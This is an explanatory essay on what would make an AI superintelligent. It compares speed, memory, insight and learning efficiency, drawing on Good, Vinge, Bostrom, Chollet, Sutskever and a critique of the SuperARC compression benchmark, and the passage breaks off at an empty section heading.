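# What would make an AI superintelligent: deeper insight and faster learning, beyond more memory and knowledge

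## What superintelligence means, and how insight and learning speed differ from knowledge

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Pocket calculators beat every mathematician at long division, and chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but neither qualifies because each handles only a narrow task. A superintelligence need not resemble a person, and most writers have in mind a computer running artificial intelligence (AI) software. They agree fairly well on the performance the word describes, but much less on what would produce it. A machine can remember more than any human researcher without having better ideas or learning a new subject faster.

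### The first definitions

Most later definitions of superintelligence derive from one by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion".

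Good's definition sets a level of performance but doesn't specify how a machine would reach it. He thought the machine would have to embody both memory and meaning, and that its designers would first need to understand more about human thought. In a line that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he said that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

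Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished two kinds of superintelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). A mind with "weak superhumanity" is of human quality but thinks faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge could not say precisely what else it would involve, but he doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would ever reach human insight. He also observed that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind.

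The most quoted definition of superintelligence now comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, reports that Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a second version from the same book, which sets a higher standard by comparing the mind with "the best current human minds" instead of humans in general.

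Neither version explains what intelligence is. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, finds three different meanings in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most of the mental tasks people do, a single quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, a huge lead in one, such as memory, doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. A commenter replied that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all of our reasoning, in which case improving those few would improve every ability. Neither the essay nor the commenter offered a measurement, so their exchange doesn't settle the question.

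### Three forms, and what each can reach

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter, compares them to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

*Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's claim that a mind sped up a million times could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind, and Wilks points out that its hands would move no faster than before.

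*Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. The comparison has to be with existing systems because a company or a scientific field already outperforms any single person. Adding members or organising them better improves a collective, and it does best on work that splits into parts. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it is poorly suited to finding one fact on the internet, because ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one would, while a person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time.

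A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, according to the definition that Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* takes from Bostrom's book. It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. Bostrom also notes that some people cannot recognise a simple tune but otherwise function normally, which suggests that the skill depends on dedicated brain circuitry. There may be other such faculties that no human has.

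The words "in practice" are needed because a clerk with enough paper and time could work through any computer program by hand. That includes the program of a quality superintelligence, although somebody would have to give it to the clerk first.

Bostrom says that the three forms differ in *direct reach*, meaning what each could do by itself, because they suit different tasks. He takes their *indirect reach*, which includes whatever a system could do by first building a system of another form, to be the same. For example, a fast mind of human quality could spend its centuries of thinking time on AI research and build a quality superintelligence, which would then solve the problems the fast mind could not.

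Wilks finds it odd that speed should lead to leaps in quality if the two are independent. He notes that faster processors did not by themselves improve the quality of AI, which came from better theories and algorithms and from greater computing capacity. That seems right about processors, but Bostrom's claim is about fast researchers, and researchers produced the better theories and algorithms. His claim depends on whether human-quality research, given enough time, can find the design of a better mind. Nobody has shown that it can, though Wilks's examples don't rule it out.

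Bostrom was also willing to call a system superintelligent if its lead lay in knowledge and speed. In Wilks's account, he imagined extending Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, until it contained the Library of Congress. It would then know much more than any person, think vastly faster, and be "(at least) weakly superintelligent". Wilks objects that Watson applied shallow techniques to a fixed set of documents and understood none of them. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a system can do with knowledge alone.

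### The chessboard with two corners missing

If you cut two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cannot exactly cover the 62 squares that remain. The philosopher Max Black published this puzzle in 1946, and in 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed it as a hard test for programs that prove theorems. There are several ways to reach the answer.

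A system with a good *memory* may have stored the sentence "dominoes cannot cover this board", which is the right answer but doesn't help with a different board. *Knowledge* includes methods as well as facts. A system that has read the standard proof can recall it and apply it to other problems, which is very useful, although the system did not discover anything.

*Search* means trying candidates until one works or none is left. A program lays a domino, lays another, gets stuck, backs up and tries again. Trying every arrangement settles the question only for the 8 × 8 board, and larger boards soon have too many arrangements to try. Researchers later proved that for McCarthy's version of the problem, resolution, a standard method of automated proof, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

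*Insight* is finding for yourself, rather than looking up, a way of seeing the problem that makes it much easier. Here, the insight is to notice the colours of the squares. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each and cannot cover the remaining board.

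The same short argument works for every board with an even number *n* of squares on each side, whereas a search would have to start again for each *n*. Each square gets one colour if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other colour if the sum is odd. The corner in row 1, column 1 has the sum 2 and the opposite corner has the sum 2*n*, so both sums are even and the corners have the same colour. Removing them leaves *n*²/2 squares of one colour and *n*²/2 − 2 of the other. Dominoes always cover equal numbers of the two colours, so they cannot cover this board.

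If the two missing squares differ in colour, the board has equal numbers of squares of each colour, but that alone does not guarantee that dominoes can cover it. A proof by Ralph Gomory, published in 1973, shows that they always can. It uses a closed path that passes through every square of the full board once. The colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves only stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes laid end to end can cover.

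Even in this small case people argued over what counts as insight. A later note on *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964), McCarthy's original memo, tells how Shmuel Winograd offered a proof that he claimed was non-creative, because it brought in no outside idea such as colour. Others then competed to produce the least creative proof of all. Winograd's runs as follows:

- The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying within the row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of upright dominoes must stick out into the second row.
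- That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares to fill, so an odd number of upright dominoes must also stick out into the third row, and so on down the board.
- There are seven boundaries between rows. Seven odd numbers add up to an odd number, so the total of upright dominoes is odd.
- The same argument applied to columns makes the total of flat dominoes odd too. Two odd numbers add up to an even number, and 31 is odd.

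Insight seems to come in degrees. Winograd did not mention colours, but his decision to count odd and even crossings still seems to have taken some creativity, because the puzzle includes no instruction to do that.

An examiner cannot tell from the colour proof alone whether a machine had the insight behind it. The proof has been in print for decades, so an AI system that writes it out today has probably recalled it. A person who had never seen the puzzle could write exactly the same proof as a program that had read fifty accounts of it.

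### What "learning faster" means

Recall, search and insight describe how a system handles a given problem, while learning speed is how quickly the system improves. "Learning speed" can refer to three separate quantities.

A learner that knows nothing about dominoes might see a series of damaged boards, each labelled as coverable by dominoes or not. The *data needed* is the number of boards it must see to judge new ones reliably. A learner that needs few has high *sample efficiency*, which the AI researcher François Chollet makes central to his definition of intelligence. The *clock time needed* is how long the learning takes. *Pooling* is the extent to which many copies of the learner can combine what each has learned.

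These can point in opposite directions. Say a program needs 10,000 boards and gets through 1,000 a second, while a student needs 20 boards and an afternoon. The program finishes in ten seconds and is by far the faster learner by the clock. It also used 500 times as much data. Now let ten copies of the program take 1,000 boards each and merge their results perfectly: the lesson takes one second, and the program still needs 10,000 boards. In the ideal case

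clock time = (examples needed × time per example) ÷ number of copies.

Faster hardware shortens the time per example, and copies of a learner can work through examples in parallel, but neither changes how many examples the learner needs. Faster hardware also helps only when computation takes up most of the time. If every example is an experiment that lasts a month, a faster processor makes almost no difference.

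Pooling knowledge between copies has no close human equivalent. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, notes that each new copy of a machine mind can start with all the knowledge of its predecessors, whereas every human child has to start over. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* likewise includes copies that "trade experiences" among the gains available before anyone improves the quality of the machine's thinking. Passing on a finished skill is easy because it only requires copying a file. Merging what copies learned separately is a further step, and in the later book Bostrom expects only some kinds of AI to be capable of it.

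Insight can improve sample efficiency, but the two are different. Once a learner notices the colours, for example, it needs no more examples of boards with two squares of the same colour missing. But a learner may also need few examples because it already knew a similar puzzle. In that case, prior knowledge looks like fast learning, just as recall can look like insight.

### The advantages of digital minds

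Bostrom lists advantages that a mind running on a computer could have over one in a biological brain. He does not sort them by memory, speed and insight, and some could fit under more than one of these headings. The list here follows the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, and the clock rates come from AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Advantage | What it amounts to | What it concerns |
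|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | |
| Faster components | About 2 billion cycles a second, against a peak of about 200 for a neuron | Speed |
| Faster internal signals | About two million times as fast as between neurons | Speed |
| More components | No skull limits their number | Memory and speed; possibly insight |
| Better memory | More storage, and more items in mind at once | Memory; possibly insight |
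| Reliable, lasting parts | Longer working life, better fit to the surroundings | Working time |
| **Software** | | |
| Easy editing | Cheap changes that do no damage | Possibly insight and sample efficiency |
| Copying | Any number of duplicates | Speed, through parallel work |
| Shared goals | Copies that want the same things | Speed of group work |
| Shared memories | Possible for some designs | Memory and pooling |
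| Dedicated modules | Purpose-built faculties, as vision is for people | Possibly insight |

Most of the firm numbers are about speed, and even those need careful interpretation. Nobody knows how much computation a mind takes, so we can't infer that a mind built from components ten million times as fast as neurons would think ten million times as fast as a person. Kaj Sotala, who compiled a similar list, cites an estimate that running a copy of a human brain would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second, a ten-million-fold range.

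The entries marked "possibly insight" have no numbers. For the number of components, Bostrom compares us with apes, whose brains differ from ours only slightly in volume and wiring but who have achieved far less. Because both volume and wiring differ, the comparison doesn't show whether size alone would be enough. For memory, Bostrom says people can hold four or five items in mind at once. Someone who could hold hundreds might notice a pattern across a whole problem that others see only in pieces. But people already write things down, and it is unclear how much that makes up for the limit.

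Dedicated modules are perhaps most directly connected to insight. People recognise a face at once because they have circuitry for it, but they work through abstract mathematics slowly with general reasoning. A mind with a comparable faculty for abstract structure might see the imbalance of colours on an unpainted board as readily as we see a face. This is speculation, since nobody has specified such a module. Easy editing would let designers, or the system itself, try such changes and keep the ones that help.

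People disagree about which advantages would make a system superintelligent. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that superior architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, "may be even more important" than processing power and memory. Others expect speed and numbers to be enough, and some doubt that any system could be much more intelligent than the best human minds.

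## The view that superintelligence is a better kind of thinking

On one view, a superintelligence is a mind that thinks better than ours, and no amount of extra speed would give a human mind the same abilities. Bostrom, Vinge and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have all argued for versions of this view. They claim that some problems would in practice be too hard for minds of human quality, even if those minds ran a million times faster than ours. This is consistent with the fact that a clerk could in principle work through any program by hand.

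### The fast dog

Vinge doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would achieve much, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because the dog would have the same kinds of thoughts, only faster. For example, a dog that can't make any progress in algebra still couldn't if it thought faster.

Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. So he thought speed would become valuable once the wiring was right.

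The dog example shows that speed isn't enough for every mind, but it's less clear that this applies to human minds. People can write down failed ideas, teach each other algebra, and study human brains in order to improve them, none of which a dog can do for its own kind. A fast mind of human quality might therefore overcome its own limits by designing a better mind.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Vinge describes the step from animals to people as a gain in speed. He says animals often adapt only as fast as natural selection changes them, whereas people can work through "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Imagining what would happen is a new kind of ability, but measuring only how fast problems are solved would show it just as a gain in speed.

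### Other animals, and people who lack one ability

In his 2014 book, Bostrom says a quality superintelligence should be at least as far above human intelligence as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Those animals have no complex structured language, make at most very simple tools, and can do little long-term planning or abstract reasoning. Brain size doesn't explain the difference. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, and Bostrom thinks elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do. He concludes that much of our achievement comes from specific features of how our brains are built.

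Bostrom's second comparison is with people who cannot recognise a simple tune. They seem to lack a particular piece of brain circuitry rather than computing power. He thinks a mind could likewise have talents no human has while using no more computing power than a human brain. He writes that we would become superintelligent if we gained a set of mental faculties as useful as the ones behind language.

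Someone who can't recognise tunes can still name a song by measuring its pitches with an instrument and looking up the sequence. This might take ten minutes where a friend needs two seconds, but it is good enough for one song. The same method would be hopeless for composing a symphony, which requires thousands of judgements about how notes sound together. This is roughly what Bostrom means by tasks that people cannot do "in practice".

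According to a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, Yudkowsky has suggested a more specific talent that humans lack, a "codic cortex", or part of the mind specialised for modelling what computer code will do. Programmers already know how to prove that a program is correct, but the work is so slow that they usually fix the bugs afterwards instead. A mind with a codic cortex might notice a bug as easily as we notice a chair in our way.

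Yudkowsky also thinks we misjudge the scale of intelligence. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to us, but their brains are very similar. He expects a larger gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, and Bostrom follows him in this. The comparison assumes that all these minds can be ranked on a single scale, which is doubtful if intelligence consists of separate abilities.

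Bostrom thinks a better kind of mind would matter most for problems that a team can't divide up, because the parts all depend on one another and nobody can check partial solutions separately. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. He puts some scientific breakthroughs in the same group, and speculates that philosophy moves slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggested instead that philosophers have lacked the right tools, such as statistics and evolutionary psychology. We'd expect slow progress under either explanation, so it doesn't favour Bostrom's.

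### Evolution's first working design

Evolution gives a separate reason to expect that better minds are possible. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, argues that evolution cannot plan ahead and that humans are only the first generally intelligent design that worked. Evolution also faced limits that engineers don't. For example, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while the hardware running an AI could fill a warehouse.

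Bostrom describes humans as roughly the least intelligent animals that could build a global civilisation. If a slightly less intelligent ancestor could have built one, it would probably have done so first. Being good at proving theorems didn't help our ancestors have more children, so our talent for mathematics is probably a by-product of something else.

This seems to me the best argument that human minds are not the best possible ones, but it doesn't show how much better a mind could be or how hard it would be to design one. AISafety.info compares AI to bulldozers, which are far stronger than people, and aeroplanes, which are far faster than birds. But insight, unlike force and speed, has no agreed unit that engineers could measure it in.

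### How insight differs from speed

Suppose a problem takes 12 steps to solve, with 10 options at each step, and only one of the trillion (10¹²) possible paths leads to the answer. If someone then finds a better *representation*, a way of describing the problem, in which only 3 options at each step are worth considering, 3¹² = 531,441 paths remain, about two million times fewer. Checking every path at one per second would take about 32,000 years in the old representation and about six days in the new one.

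A computer two million times faster would have done just as well here, but it would do worse than the better representation on longer problems. With *n* steps, the representation reduces the work by a factor of (10/3)ⁿ, which grows with every step, whereas faster hardware gives the same speedup regardless of the number of steps.

| Steps | Paths with 10 options | Paths with 3 options | Gain from the representation | Gain from hardware a million times faster |
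|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 729 | About 1,400 times | 1 million times |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 531,441 | About 1.9 million times | 1 million times |
| 24 | 10²⁴ | About 282 billion | About 3.5 trillion times | 1 million times |

For problems of up to 11 steps, the faster hardware would help more than the new representation. At 24 steps, a machine that checked a million paths a second would need about 32 billion years in the old representation and a little over three days in the new one.

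These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has counted the options in a real research problem, and a real insight wouldn't remove exactly seven at every step. It might make the search unnecessary, as colouring the squares does for the damaged chessboard. A representation can also mislead by leaving out the only option that works, in which case the search will be quick but will fail.

The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the representation. A fast mind of human quality could look for a better representation instead of searching through paths. If it can always find one eventually, it can gain insight through speed. Bostrom thinks some frameworks may be too deep or complicated for people to discover or use effectively, but he cannot give an example, and perhaps no human could.

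Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about whether quality and speed differ at all. One commenter considered an algorithm that divides a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Making the algorithm 10% faster means it does every job 10% faster, but improving the quality of its answers may suddenly let it do a job it could not do before, such as getting within 15% of the best possible division. Another commenter replied that quantity can sometimes replace quality. A cleverly designed medical trial needs fewer patients, but a plain design with more patients can give an equally reliable answer. Both are right about their own examples, because adding patients is a practical substitute for a better design, while doing 3.5 trillion times as much searching usually isn't practical.

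### An attempt to measure it

Insight is hard to test for because a correct answer may come from memory. Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim et al., *Nature Communications*, 2026) by treating intelligence as compression and prediction.

The idea comes from *algorithmic information theory*, which measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits of 010101… have low complexity because one line of code can print them all. Running that program a little longer also predicts the next digit. A sequence with no pattern has no description much shorter than itself. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil called compression "basically the history of science". Astronomers, for example, replaced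 long lists of planetary positions with a few laws. The colour proof for the chessboard is compression in the same sense, because one short argument covers every board with an even number of squares on each side.

No program can find the shortest description of every sequence, so Zenil's group uses an approximation. Their software runs a huge number of tiny programs and records which short sequences each one produces. For a longer sequence, it cuts the digits into blocks, looks up each block, and combines the results.

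In the main test, the group gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and 90 sequences of whole numbers, and asked for a formula that would reproduce each. They sorted the correct answers into real formulas, lists of the positions where the ones occur, and plain copies of the sequence. The score is

score = *d*₁*p*₁ + *d*₂*p*₂/10 + *d*₃*p*₃/100

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the proportions of real formulas, position lists and copies among all the answers. Each *d* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how compact those answers are. Wrong answers earn nothing, and a perfect score is 1.

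The group based its ranking on the zeros and ones alone. Every language model did badly:

| Model | What it answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Position lists only | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% real formulas, 14% position lists, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| Gemini (an early version) | Copies only | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | All wrong | 0.000 |

The group separately tested how well three forecasting models could predict the last digit of patterned sequences of zeros and ones. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models depend on patterns they have seen before, and that newer versions often do worse than older ones. Zenil agreed with Nautilus' interviewer that developers are tuning their models to look intelligent on tests designed around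 people.

I doubt the scores support such a strong conclusion. A model could score 0.008 by copying out every sequence, which ChatGPT-5.2 can surely do. The newer models may have scored zero because they attempted real formulas and got them wrong, in which case they scored worse for trying something harder. Claude 3.5 found more real formulas than any other model, but it ranks below ChatGPT-4.5, which found none. If a sequence has no pattern, the group's own theory implies that a copy is about the best description available, yet the scoring gives a copy a hundredth of the weight of a formula.

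The models did much better on sequences of whole numbers. The group attributes this to memory, since many such sequences are famous, so it left them out of the ranking. That explanation may be correct, but leaving them out makes the ranking depend on one rather unusual kind of puzzle. The group also used the simplest possible prompt and gave no examples, so a different prompt might have produced better answers.

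In the paper's table, the group's own compression method gets the perfect score of 1 "by design". The paper presents this method as an example of superintelligence, although it does far less than the range of intellectual work that the word usually implies. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a system could excel at their test and have no common sense. They also report no human score on the test, so we can't use it to judge whether any system thinks better than a person. Zenil also has a commercial interest in the subject. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) identifies him as the founder of Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a company that applies what it calls superintelligence to healthcare.

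The newest models in the table date from 2025, and Zenil's opinion has since shifted a little. In the June 2026 interview he said that researchers who expect pattern matching and more data to produce general intelligence were "more right than I believed at the beginning". He mentioned recent AI solutions to old mathematical problems, though he partly credited the logical tools that developers now attach to language models. The idea that insight is compression still seems useful to me, but this test is a poor way to measure it.

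### Did the step from ape to human happen only once?

The comparison with animals has a serious weakness, because language also gives people the knowledge that earlier generations worked out and passed on. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum essay, calls this a "huge confounding factor" and suggests that humans might be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates. On this hypothesis, humans have an inborn ability for complex language that other primates lack, and shared knowledge accounts for most of the remaining difference.

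If that's true, the step from ape to human may have been a threshold that a species crosses only once. Other animals each have to start almost from nothing, but any idea that one person can put into words is available to everyone else. A superintelligence could be much better than we are at using language and shared knowledge, but gaining them wouldn't set it apart from us, because we already have them. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that human minds can already understand anything that any mind can.

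Bostrom replies that many distinctly human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, which have no large civilisation to draw on. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire those abilities even when people train them intensively, and ants don't acquire them even though they live in large, well-organised societies. So he thinks the difference must lie mostly in the brain.

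The hunter-gatherer example is weaker than it looks because, as a comment on *Superintelligence 5* points out, even an isolated band belongs to a much larger group if you count the earlier generations who taught it what it knows. Separating the effects of the brain from those of culture would require raising people without any culture, which nobody would do.

The trained chimpanzees are better evidence, because they have access to human culture through their trainers but can't absorb most of it. That makes it hard to believe that culture alone explains the gap. But an inborn human ability for language would explain this limit equally well, and *How Smart Are Humans?* already assumes one. So the reply shows that a change in the brain was necessary the first time, but not that another change of similar importance is available.

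There could be a second threshold above human thinking. Before language existed, no ape could have described what it was missing, and we might be in the same position. That makes it unwise to rule out a second threshold, but it isn't evidence that one exists. I think the comparison with animals shows only that minds can differ in kind.

### What this view predicts

If superintelligence is a better kind of thinking, a weaker system should be unable to solve some problems with any practical amount of computing. It would fail even if you ran it a million times longer or ran a million copies, unless it first designed a better system. A system with more insight would solve the same problems with a modest amount of computing. If speed is all that matters, enough extra computing should always let the weaker system catch up.

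The lead should also grow with the depth of the problem, as it does in the search example. A system that only thinks a hundred times faster should have the same hundredfold lead on short and long problems, at least when thinking is all that takes time. Progress should also look uneven, with some problems going from impossible to easy when a new system appears. The solutions should often contain a new idea that makes related problems easier, whereas a long search may produce only one answer.

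A learner that needs less data would have its greatest advantage in an unfamiliar subject, and would lose much of that advantage once a slower learner had learned the same material. Deeper insight should still help when both systems have all the relevant knowledge. A fair test of insight would therefore give two systems the same knowledge, then give the weaker one more computing power to see whether it catches up. This is hard to do with commercial AI models, because a new model has usually been trained on more text than the old one as well as being better at reasoning.

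## The view that superintelligence is a faster learner

Some researchers think that a superintelligence would stand out by how quickly it learns. It might start out knowing less than today's language models, but it would soon learn to do an unfamiliar job better than any person.

### A mind that could learn any job

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about what he is trying to build (*Ilya Sutskever*).

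Sutskever thinks the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has misled people. It caught on as a reaction to narrow programs, such as chess programs that could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, so people came to imagine a machine that can already do everything. *Pre-training*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, strengthened that impression because more pre-training made models better at almost everything at once. He says a human being is not an AGI by this standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

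Sutskever would instead release something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who doesn't know very much yet. Somebody would tell it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the work by trial and error. Patel asked whether Sutskever meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and he said yes.

When first deployed, this system would not far exceed the best humans at anything except learning. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on how soon it far exceeds them at other things too. A machine that took ten years to become a good doctor would have little advantage over a human trainee, unless it could then copy itself with its skills.

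Sutskever says current models are a long way from this because they "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike the ones they learned from. He gives the example of a model that gets excellent marks on difficult programming tests but introduces a second bug when a programmer asks it to fix one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

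Sutskever explains the contrast with two students of competitive programming, in which people race to solve set problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find, as well as on generated variations.

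The story is persuasive but explains little. We expect the second student to do well because success after 100 hours suggests a talent that would carry over to other work. It doesn't follow that the extra practice harmed the first student. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said only that such people have "it" and that he had known one at university.

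To explain how people learn without a teacher, Sutskever draws on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task and a grader scores the result. The model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and in the simplest version it learns nothing until then. A *value function* lets the model learn sooner by estimating along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thinks that teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours because they have a reliable sense of how badly they are driving. Even so, he says that a model without a value function could learn everything it could learn with one, just more slowly. He considers poor generalisation the deeper problem.

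Sutskever says he has ideas about what is missing but can't discuss them in public, so nobody outside his company can judge them. The company had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview and has an interest in people believing that these ideas exist.

### What counts as learning efficiently

The student who needs only 100 hours may be a better learner, or may have known more at the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet tried to separate these possibilities by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

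*Priors* are what a system has before it starts learning the task. Chollet adopts a theory from developmental psychology that people are born expecting the world to contain solid objects that persist, some of which are agents with goals. The theory also holds that people have an innate sense of small numbers and simple geometry. *Experience* is the practice or data the system gets on the task. If two systems have similar priors and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

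Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill by writing the solution into the program, which amounts to giving it unlimited prior knowledge, or by supplying unlimited training data. Either way, the system may perform superbly and still be unable to learn anything else.

Chollet measures the *difficulty of generalisation* by the length of computer programs. Let *T* be the shortest program that gets everything right in training, and *S* the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Then

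difficulty = *H*(*S* given *T*) ÷ *H*(*S*)

where *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* given *T*) is the length of the shortest program that can produce *S* when it has *T* to work from. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that every damaged chessboard in training lacks two squares of the same colour. Dominoes can't cover any of these boards, so the shortest perfect program answers "no" every time. If the test contains only more boards of this kind, that program is still right and the difficulty is zero. If the test also includes boards that lack one square of each colour, a correct program has to compare the colours of the missing squares. Starting from the "no" program hardly helps, so the difficulty is close to 1. A system that passes this harder test after the same training must have already had some useful knowledge or worked out something that its examples did not require.

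Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that acquiring them efficiently is a sign of intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable. A mathematician who spends five years on one theorem, using methods she learned as a student, acquires few new skills but may show great insight.

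Chollet's definition of intelligence leaves room for superintelligence. He argues that human intelligence is broad but still specialised, much as a fit human body can swim and climb but can't survive on Venus. He sees no reason to assume that people learn as efficiently as possible. A machine might learn the same range of tasks from less experience, or handle a wider range.

### How much a better learning curve is worth

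Learners usually make fewer mistakes as they see more data, but with diminishing returns. A common way to describe this is a *power law*:

error = *c* ÷ *D*ᵃ

Here *D* is the amount of data, *c* is a constant, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the error falls as the data grows. Patel mentions that pre-training follows a power law of this sort, which relates a model's prediction error to its data, size or training compute. To halve the error, a learner needs 2^(1/*a*) times as much data.

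| Exponent | Extra data to halve the error | Extra data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

Suppose two learners both get 10% of their answers wrong after 100 examples, and a job allows no more than 1% wrong. The learner with an exponent of 0.5 needs 10,000 examples to reach that level, while the one with an exponent of 0.1 needs a trillion. At one example per second, the first would finish in under three hours and the second in about 32,000 years.

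A computer 100 million times faster would let the poor learner keep up if there were a trillion examples to learn from, but for many jobs there aren't. No disease has had a trillion patients, and in experimental science the next example may be months away.

A learner can also have the same exponent but a smaller *c*, so that its error is lower from the start and it saves the same proportion of data at every level of skill. A higher exponent saves a larger proportion the lower the error the learner has to reach, just as a better representation helps most on long problems. Sutskever's claim that people generalise better could refer to either advantage. The exponents in the table are only illustrations, and real learning curves may flatten out because some errors remain however much data the learner gets.

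### Pooling what many copies learn

A machine could make up for learning slowly by running many copies of itself and combining what they learn. If 1,000 copies of a program each work for a day and then merge everything they have learned, they gain 1,000 days of experience, or about 2.7 years. In a year they would gain 1,000 years of experience. They would complete the 10,000 hours that Sutskever's first student spent on practice in ten hours.

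Patel thinks this could be enough for superintelligence. He imagines copies of one model learning different jobs throughout the economy and combining what they learn, so that a single model can do every job. The model would not have to improve its own design. Sutskever replied that he expects such a system to produce rapid economic growth, though he found it hard to say how rapid.

Under the power law, pooling across copies helps a poor learner much less than a good one. A thousand times more data only halves the error if the exponent is 0.1, but cuts it by a factor of about 32 if the exponent is 0.5. Pooling is therefore a weak substitute for the efficiency that Sutskever wants.

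A thousand copies working for one day also don't get the same experience as one copy working for 2.7 years. On their first day in an office, the copies would mostly learn the same things, such as where the files are. Some lessons only make sense after earlier ones. Others depend on slow results, which more copies can't speed up. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug today may not find out for a year whether it worked.

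A language model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Two copies that learn different things end up with different weights, so merging them requires producing one set that contains what both copies learned.

The most dependable method is to train one model on the records of what every copy did. But this takes a lot of computing, and the copies learn nothing until the training is over. Developers can also have the copies share their weight changes every few moments and adopt the average. This keeps the copies from drifting apart, but it requires a fast connection between them.

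Averaging the weights of copies that have already drifted apart can badly damage a skill they all share. For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and two copies both learn to multiply by 4. One uses the weights 4 and 1, and the other uses 1 and 4. Averaging them gives 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged model multiplies its input by 6.25 instead of 4. Large models have vastly more ways to store the same skill, so merging them requires either matching up the parts that do the same work or keeping the copies similar enough to avoid the problem.

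Instead of sharing what they learn through their weights, copies could write notes for one another, as people have done since the invention of writing. This takes little compute and works between very different systems, but notes can convey only what the writer can put into words.

### Children, language models and evolution

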